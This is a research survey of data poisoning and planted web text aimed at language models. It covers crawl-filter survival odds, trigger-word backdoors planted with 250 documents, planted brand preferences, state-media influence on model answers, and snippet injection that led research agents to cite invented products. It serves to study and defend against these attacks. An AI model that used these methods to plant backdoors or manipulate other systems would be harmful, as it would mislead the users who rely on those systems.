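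### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues addressed both gaps with HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a training set:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages on which an outsider can place text. P(captured) is the chance that the crawler saves this text and extraction keeps it. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The researchers applied the method to readers' comments, such as the praise a restaurant owner might leave under food blog articles.

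They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these. The researchers then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, and 5.5% passed. The estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The 5.5% combines three filters. The first applies simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses. The second keeps only English, and the third is a small model that scores the quality of the writing. If someone tried to plant a comment on 100,000 pages drawn at random from the crawl, these rates would leave about 134 poisoned pages:

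| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The 0.13% figure is low mainly because most pages have nowhere to comment. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the training set is about 4%. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into a corpus. An attacker who skipped pages with nowhere to comment would need to try only about 6,300.

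The estimate is also too high in one respect, because the 3.4% includes every page that displays comments, and many of those sites require an account to post. In a larger count by the same researchers, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without one. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. To post on the rest, an attacker would need accounts on many sites, which would make the comment spam a Sybil attack.

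The wording of a comment made little difference. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, did not clearly improve the survival rate. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters score each page as a whole, and a few dozen words at the bottom barely change the score.

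Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, it removed nearly all the planted text that looked artificial. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a nonsense word meant to trigger a backdoor survived in 6.7%. But planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because they looked like ordinary text and a rewriter is supposed to preserve what a page says.

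### Why advertisements stay out

Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements, so advertising may be a harder way to plant text in training data than it looks. Anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites, but almost 93% of the slots checked were empty placeholders that a script had not yet filled.

A crawler that runs scripts captures little more advertising text. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, and three quarters of the ad slots filled with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The test covered only advertisements that automated exchanges place. A sponsored article is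 part of the page's own text, so this protection does not apply to it.

### What the comment estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted comments to a copy of WordPress, the most common comment software, on their own machine rather than to real sites, and extraction kept the comments. They say they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack, because a saved page does not show whether the site blocks automated posts or whether a moderator deletes them before the crawler arrives.

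They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. The comparison counts pages rather than words, so a 37-word comment under a long article counts as much as a full Wikipedia entry. An attacker would also have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments to reach the full 0.13%.

The estimate relies on one set of filters, and others give very different results. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed false material to crawlers. The filters for DCLM kept 0.1% of it, those for FineWeb 13.0%, and those for C4, an older Google collection, 50.8%. DCLM's filters also kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages, so their low figure for Poison Fountain is not evidence that they are good at detecting falsehoods.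 Filters for computer code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code, although about two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples contained errors such as broken logic or invented functions.

Researchers at CISPA also looked for planted text in real archives, which avoids relying on simulated posts. Reddit users had disclosed eight web addresses that served text meant to poison or trap crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three of them, all run by developers of the poisoning or trapping tools. It saved no such text from the other five, one of which was an independent copy of Poison Fountain.

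To see whether any of this text got past a developer's filters, the researchers searched two 2025 crawls in the released FineWeb dataset. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages in those crawls from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made text. One of the 36 was in FineWeb. It was gibberish, but the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, which predicts about one page in 36. This match supports estimating survival by simulation, but only weakly, because it rests on a single page.

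### Propaganda in the archive and in a model

The Pravda network's pages are also in Common Crawl, and DFRLab argues that their rapid growth there will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. But DFRLab found only about 40,000 English-language articles, compared with about two billion pages in a single monthly crawl. It also did not check how many of the articles would pass a developer's filters.

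DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned from propaganda in the archive. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model with public weights. A base model has had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. A close match is good evidence that the article was in the training data, because several paragraphs are very unlikely to match word for word by chance.

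Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved the article at least 17 times that year. The same test was not possible for the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data end in December 2023.

By contrast, Llama did not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

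Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, mostly failed to get its articles into training data. Its pages load the articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without them. Paid press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts. Llama almost reproduced one that promoted a Chinese state documentary about the Iraq War, and it also completed firms' telephone numbers and web addresses from other announcements.

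This evidence does not show that Common Crawl was the source. Other sites often repost RT's articles, and press releases are written to be republished, so Meta could have collected the same text elsewhere. Even if a page is in a crawl, a developer may not have trained on it, and a model's recitation of a text does not identify which copy it learned from. The successful tests also involved material that its publishers had distributed openly, and DFRLab has not shown that a model learned from the Pravda network's disguised sites.

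### Scam addresses in generated code

The evidence that fraudulent text has entered training data is stronger, though also indirect. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency. The program sent his wallet's private key to a scam site, and within 30 minutes he had lost about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, all sites that programmers trust. These pages could look like independent sources to a reader or a crawler.

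To measure how common the problem was, Chen and colleagues collected known scam pages and had language models write ordinary programming requests based on them. They gave these requests to four models without access to search, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious code and tested them on seven models released in 2025. These models produced malicious code between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time.

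Those rates do not apply to ordinary programmers, because every request began with a scam page and the second set contained only the most effective requests. The researchers inferred from the output that the addresses were in the training data. That is the most likely explanation for many of them, but scammers choose names that sound official, so a model that invents a plausible address could sometimes match a real scam address by chance.

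A direct search of the training data can show whether a planted page survived filtering. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of text that the SwissAI project had already filtered for its own language model. Most searches took milliseconds. Outsiders can build such an index only if the developer shares the data, and commercial AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store.

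### State media and the sites that opt out

FineWeb is public, so researchers can measure what is in it after filtering. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, to create a dataset called WorldStateMedia. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, as well as government-controlled outlets such as RT. The dataset shows how much of a training set a few determined publishers can supply, though this is not a Sybil attack because the outlets publish under their own names.

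In English, the share is small, between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pages from each crawl, but government-controlled outlets grew from 39% of those pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues calculated this rise by applying each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classifications, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

Part of the increase came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The jump after mid-2024 came about because pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers telling crawlers not to collect their pages.

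Other evidence supports that explanation. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as classified by the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

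A training set can therefore shift towards unreliable sources even if nobody plants more text. The effect is gradual, because developers can still use crawls from before a newspaper opted out, and some AI companies may pay publishers for their articles. The shift probably matters most to developers who rely on recent public crawls.

Planted text also matters more in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. The figure for Māori is 6.8%, all of it from independent broadcasters, so a high share is not always a sign of propaganda. The whole Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, of which about 30,000 come from state media. The 40,000 Pravda articles are a tiny fraction of the billions of English pages, but they would equal almost a quarter of the Uyghur collection if they were in Uyghur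 and passed the filters. Waight and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature* that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media makes a model more favourable to China's government, so these shares may affect what models say.

Li and colleagues also used the articles as a source for retrieval. They asked four models from 2024 which country disputed territories such as Crimea belonged to, with each question put in the languages of the rival claimants. When a question was in one claimant's language and the models received articles only from that country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which those outlets write for foreign readers. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but less likely to agree with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy. The researchers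 have not yet repeated the experiment with newer models.

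## What planted text does to a trained model

Planted text that gets through crawling and filtering can affect a model in several ways. It can create a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger. It can shift a preference or belief, which affects anyone who asks about the subject. The model may also memorise the wording and reproduce it. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. If the restaurant owner's reviews reached a training set in bulk, a model might complete one of them word for word from its opening and still recommend a competitor.

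### A backdoor from 250 documents

The best-known result on poisoned training data concerns backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models.

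Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until somebody typed the trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers tested for this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

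The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would require more than 20 times as much text for the largest model as for the smallest.

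Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the greater dilution of poisoned documents in their training data. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution by itself seems to matter little.

They got a similar result with a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor. They also planted examples in fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share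 of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But someone who can only post on the web usually has no access to fine-tuning data.

### Why 250 pages do not change an opinion

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Because clean documents do not contain the trigger, training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Clean documents can counteract a planted opinion, however. A corpus with 250 pages that praise Boeing over Airbus will also contain many other pages about both companies, and training on those also changes the model's weights. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted documents can change a model's opinions.

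Models also learn to produce gibberish easily. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote in its own account that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant. The gibberish test also took place after pretraining but before any post-training.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them to be helpful and safe. The gibberish backdoor survived when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens, but had no clear effect at a tenth of that amount. These thresholds are consistent with the later result, where 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were too few and 250 were enough. A backdoor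 meant to switch off a model's refusals did not survive safety training, even when poison made up 0.1% of the data. Its trigger still disturbed the model's answers, but often made them incoherent rather than harmful.

The 250 documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' estimates had about 50. Their calculation that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages assumes that a page with one short comment has the same effect as one of these long documents. Neither team tested that assumption. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens instead, the attacker would need about 34 times as many pages.

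Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting a page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. A trigger also has no effect unless it appears in the model's input, and someone looking for a restaurant in Austin won't type a code word. Triggers are more useful to website owners, who could put them on their own pages to stop a poisoned model from interpreting those pages.

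### Preferences before and after fine-tuning

A planted preference needs no trigger, so it is closer to what a seller or a propagandist wants. Graf and colleagues tested three rival pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, citing reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They counted a model as having the planted preference if it gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

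The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. Without planted text, the largest model preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of tests, close to an even split. When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the figure rose by 11.2 points to 63.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on clean conversations, which reduced the gap to 2.3 points: the poisoned version preferred the chosen company in 53.6% of tests and the clean one in 51.3%.

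A gap of 2.3 points is hard to tell from noise in an experiment with only three pairs of companies. After fine-tuning, even the clean models ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% across sizes. Planting a hundred times as much text made little difference in the largest model, which kept a gap of 2.6 points, or 14% of its original shift. With that much planted text, the smallest model kept 7.4 points, about 40% of its original shift.

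These figures also come from transcripts that label the user and the assistant, the format that suits the attacker best. Graf and colleagues repeated the highest dose with text without labels, which is how a reader's comment would normally look. Before fine-tuning, this shifted the largest model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the transcripts did. After fine-tuning, the effect disappeared (−0.3 points).

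Zhang, Rando and colleagues reached the more worrying conclusion that models trained with 0.1% of their data poisoned still favoured the planted answers after two rounds of fine-tuning. They had planted preferences between 50 pairs of competing products and false answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. Their 7-billion-parameter model told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

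The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations in the formats of five real chatbots, and poison in that form may carry over more easily to a model later trained to chat. They planted up to 100 million tokens, about twice the largest amount in Graf and colleagues' experiment, and used different fine-tuning data. They also found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility to planted beliefs. The protection that fine-tuning gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters therefore may not extend to much larger commercial models.

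Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought it practical for an attacker to plant 0.1% of a training corpus. They reasoned that Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied, and that well-timed edits of the kind Carlini and colleagues described could have poisoned about 0.27% of OLMo's training data. But Wikipedia supplies only a tiny fraction of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 collection, so the same edits would probably affect a far smaller share.

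Medical misinformation has affected models even when it made up a much smaller share of the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, an open text collection, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes one test in which the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation and recorded a 4.8% increase in harmful content. They generated the 2,000 articles containing this misinformation for five dollars.

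The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Alber and colleagues put the articles directly into the dataset, so the five dollars covered writing them but not getting 2,000 pages past a crawler and a set of filters.

### Share or count

In a corpus of six trillion tokens, 0.001% is 60 million tokens, or about 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that about 4% of comments already on a page reach the training set, so an attacker would have to post on about 30 million pages. Common Crawl's monthly archive has roughly 70 million pages with comments, if the rate Graf and colleagues found applies to the whole archive.

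An attacker's task is much easier if the effect depends on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data. For Graf and colleagues' largest model, 0.001% of the training data was only about 520,000 tokens, or 10,400 comments. An attacker could expect to get that many comments into a training set by posting on about 260,000 pages. The effort needed to shift a model's preferences therefore differs more than a hundredfold depending on whether share or amount matters.

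Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share, but because they used about 40 training tokens per parameter throughout, it is easy to convert the shares into amounts. Sorted by amount, some of their results look like this:

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of data | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
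| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, the number of planted tokens is a fairly good predictor of the shift, but their share of the training data is a poor one. About 270,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models by similar amounts, although the share was ten times higher in the smaller model. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The number of tokens is still an imperfect predictor, since 600,000 moved the 150-million-parameter model clearly more than 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter one. After fine-tuning, it no longer predicts the shift well, because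 less of the effect of the same amount of text remains in a larger model.

Graf and colleagues' experiment provides weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues have for backdoors. Every larger model also had a larger corpus, so the larger models' greater ability to learn from each example may have hidden the effect of dilution. Graf and colleagues did not train models of one size on different amounts of clean text. The planted material was also unusually repetitive. The largest model's 520,000 planted tokens came from 40 short texts, so each text appeared about 260 times. The preference did carry over to questions that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than the exact wording. But the models had almost no preference between the companies to begin with, and a belief that most of the corpus supports may be harder to change.

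*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on mixtures of correct and false statements. The higher the proportion of false statements, the more often the models switched to the false answer. When at least 90% of the statements were false, models of every size gave false answers to more than 55% of the questions. A model would give the same answer for a long stretch of training and then switch abruptly. When all the statements were false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens.

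That seems to suggest that the share of planted text matters more than the count, but the two studies varied different shares. *Layer of Truth* varied the balance between true and false statements about the same facts, while Graf and colleagues varied the proportion of planted text in a whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with cars or vaccines. Most of the results would make sense if unrelated text weakens a planted claim very little and contradicting text weakens it a lot. The backdoor trigger is the extreme case because almost nothing in the corpus contradicts it, and an invented restaurant would come close.

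Alber and colleagues' result fits this less well. Accurate writing about vaccines is plentiful, yet one million tokens of falsehoods still had a modest effect. None of these published experiments settles the question for a model the size of today's commercial systems. Until one does, the low share of planted text in a huge corpus is poor reassurance about subjects with little other coverage, and the figure of 250 documents is an unreliable guide to widely covered subjects.

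### One script in millions of documents

Governments publish far more text than any comment spammer, and some of it already affects commercial models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues) presents six studies that follow this influence from the training data to the answers users receive. Five are about China, where the researchers could trace some articles to instructions from the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

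The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, some of which had appeared in commercial papers. A reader who saw the same account in ten of those papers might count ten sources when there was only one, an error Bara calls an epistemic Sybil. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched the wording of these articles.

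More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to places where readers and filters could not easily tell its origin.

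Researchers cannot tell from an open collection what commercial developers train on, so they next tested commercial models for memorised wording. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave the models the first half of each, and checked whether the models completed the rest nearly word for word. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

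This is good evidence that the models had trained on the phrases, and it complements DFRLab's test with a Russian article. The researchers deliberately chose wording that was likely to be memorised, so the result does not mean that the models had memorised 3% to 10% of Chinese state media. Completing a slogan also does not show that a model will defend it when asked for an opinion. The match rate and the memorisation test show that the text is in the training data, but they do not measure how it affects the model.

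### From state media to a model's answers

To find out what such text does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled news about similar subjects that had no government script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They then gave all the versions the same fine-tuning on English instructions.

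After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on the other documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Models trained on 64,000 documents were also asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The one trained on web pages said it was, as did the original model. The one trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

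This is the only one of the six studies that provides causal evidence that state media in training data changes a model's answers. The comparison with other Chinese text shows that the effect is not simply a result of learning more Chinese. The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially those that share tokens with Chinese, such as Japanese. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

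Like 250, the figure of 6,400 should not be treated as a general threshold for how much planted text it takes to change a model. The finding that answers were "more favourable in 80% of comparisons" also doesn't show how much more favourable they were. The articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence than text from earlier stages, and Llama 2 had seen little other Chinese material. Both conditions favoured the planted text more than ordinary pretraining would. Waight and colleagues accept that they cannot know how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

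The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they varied the language of the question. If a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media should have more influence on those answers. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions, one originally in Chinese and one in English, translated into a common language so that the assistants did not know which was which. For questions about China's leaders and institutions, they chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

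The researchers also used language models as judges. Claude Opus rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus itself. The same pattern appeared in the fifth study, which replaced the researchers' questions with ones that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so the researchers' phrasing is unlikely to explain it.

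In both audits, the researchers chose the language of each question, so the results can show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer. They cannot show that state media is the reason, because Chinese writers with no link to the state may also describe their country more warmly than foreigners do, and companies may fine-tune their models differently in different languages.

The final study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable to its government the answers in its national language tended to be, relative to those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages or were slightly less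 favourable in the national language.

This result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the cause cannot be that some languages are more positive about every country. Censorship is harder to separate from propaganda. A government that removes criticism from the web can make the remaining text more favourable without publishing anything. A model trained on that text would give much the same answers, but there would be no planted text for a filter to find.

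The commercial models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with newer models, and report the same results. They argue that state influence on training data is the best single explanation for all six studies, though they concede that each study alone could be explained in other ways. The argument is persuasive for China, where the Llama experiment supplies a mechanism, but for the other 37 countries it depends on the assumption that the same mechanism is at work.

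Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. State media wrote for human readers and published without a paywall, and their text ended up in training data because AI companies collect what is freely available. Unlike the text planted in the experiments on backdoors and brands, it was not written to influence models, though a model's weights don't record a writer's intent. The researchers worry that governments now have a reason to influence models deliberately.

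## How planted text reaches an agent that searches the web

Text that an agent finds through search does not have to survive a crawl archive, filters and months of training. However, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, notes that an outsider cannot know an agent's queries in advance, which is a barrier for anyone who publishes a single false page. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech showed in May 2026 that an attacker could get around this barrier by adding a sentence to a page that the agent was likely to find anyway.

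### From one question to a cited report

The Cornell researchers studied three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, because they could watch every step the agents took. Given a question such as where to find the best Mexican food near Austin, STORM runs three rounds of searches from each of three perspectives. Co-STORM sets up a conversation between several AI "experts", which search as they talk. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics two levels deep and searches on each branch. In the experiment, all three sent their queries to Google through the same commercial service.

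Each search result comes with a snippet of about 25 words. For Reddit, the agents usually see only this snippet, because the site blocks their simple requests for the full page. The agents then cut down the material they have collected. STORM joins everything it has found into one text and stops at 4,000 words. Co-STORM allows 1,000 words per conversation turn and stores whatever its experts cite in a knowledge base. OmniThink splits the text into chunks of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each section of the planned report. Finally, a language model writes the report from the remaining text and adds the sources.

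None of the three screens the text within a page. If a search returns a Reddit thread, the agent receives a comment a stranger added yesterday along with the rest of the thread.

### Why many searches return the same pages

The most useful page for an attacker is one that comes up however the user words the question. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a score they call recurrence:

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

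Here Q is a group of related questions, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and the bracket equals 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise. If the agent retrieves a Reddit thread for seven of eleven questions about Austin's Mexican restaurants, the thread's recurrence is 7/11, or 0.64. The YouTube video that OmniThink found for all eleven product-comparison questions has a recurrence of 1, the maximum. Recurrence measures only how often the agent retrieves a page, and the agent may still ignore the page each time.

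The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps for divorced men over 50 and how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service. Most were rephrasings written by a language model. The researchers drew the topics at random from a list they had compiled of subjects that people discuss in forums and that somebody might profit from manipulating, so the results do not describe web searches in general.

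STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages were on eight sites with user-generated content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM searched the most widely but also had the most recurring pages, with 163 compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink, and it retrieved one of them for 16 questions. This is probably because an agent's queries differ much more in wording than in subject, so a search engine keeps returning the same popular threads.

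The overlap varied by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements. The researchers think health authorities and similar sources dominate the results for supplements.

Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so an edit to one of those pages could reach both. The overlap is partly due to the experiment, in which both used the same search engine. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same prompts on one day in June. Of the 528 pages cited, 96.4% appeared in only one of the four, so a thread that recurs in one company's product may never appear in another's.

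The services have more in common at the level of whole sites. In the same study, each engine's ten most-cited domains supplied between 28.6% and 33.8% of its citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the top 25 domains supplied 15.6% of Copilot's citations and 31.6% of Perplexity's. Concentration can be much higher in China. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search services and found that the top 20 domains supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations but 70.8% of Baidu Wenxin's. Many of these sites accept posts from anyone. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the publishing platforms behind commonly cited sites, and met only low or medium barriers on 15 of them.

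### Exposure, citation and mention

To find out how often an added sentence would reach the final report, Zhang and colleagues reused the simulation from the run with the invented Mexican restaurant. They added about 13 words to a chosen page's snippet whenever that page came up in the agent's search results, and otherwise left the results unchanged. The added words promoted something invented, such as a dating app called SilverPath or a service called CancelEase that helps customers leave Xfinity. The researchers never posted any of this on the live web.

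They counted three events separately:

- Exposure: the search returned a chosen page, with the added text, to the agent.
- Citation: the report cited that page.
- Mention: the report named the invented product or service.

A report may cite a thread for some other fact and never name the product, so a citation does not mean that the attack worked. The product never appeared in a report without exposure, which gives

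P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention after exposure).

With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM received the added text in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, so the overall rate was

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, or 30.7%.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation after exposure | Mention after exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
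| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM's citation rate is 100% because every snippet it receives goes into its knowledge base. OmniThink was the hardest to influence because a planted sentence has to be among the three closest chunks before the model that writes the report can use it. STORM named the invented products most often overall because it searches more and was therefore more likely to find the altered page, although Co-STORM was slightly more susceptible once exposed to it. More searching increased the risk from a single bad source, even though thorough research is supposed to protect users from relying on one.

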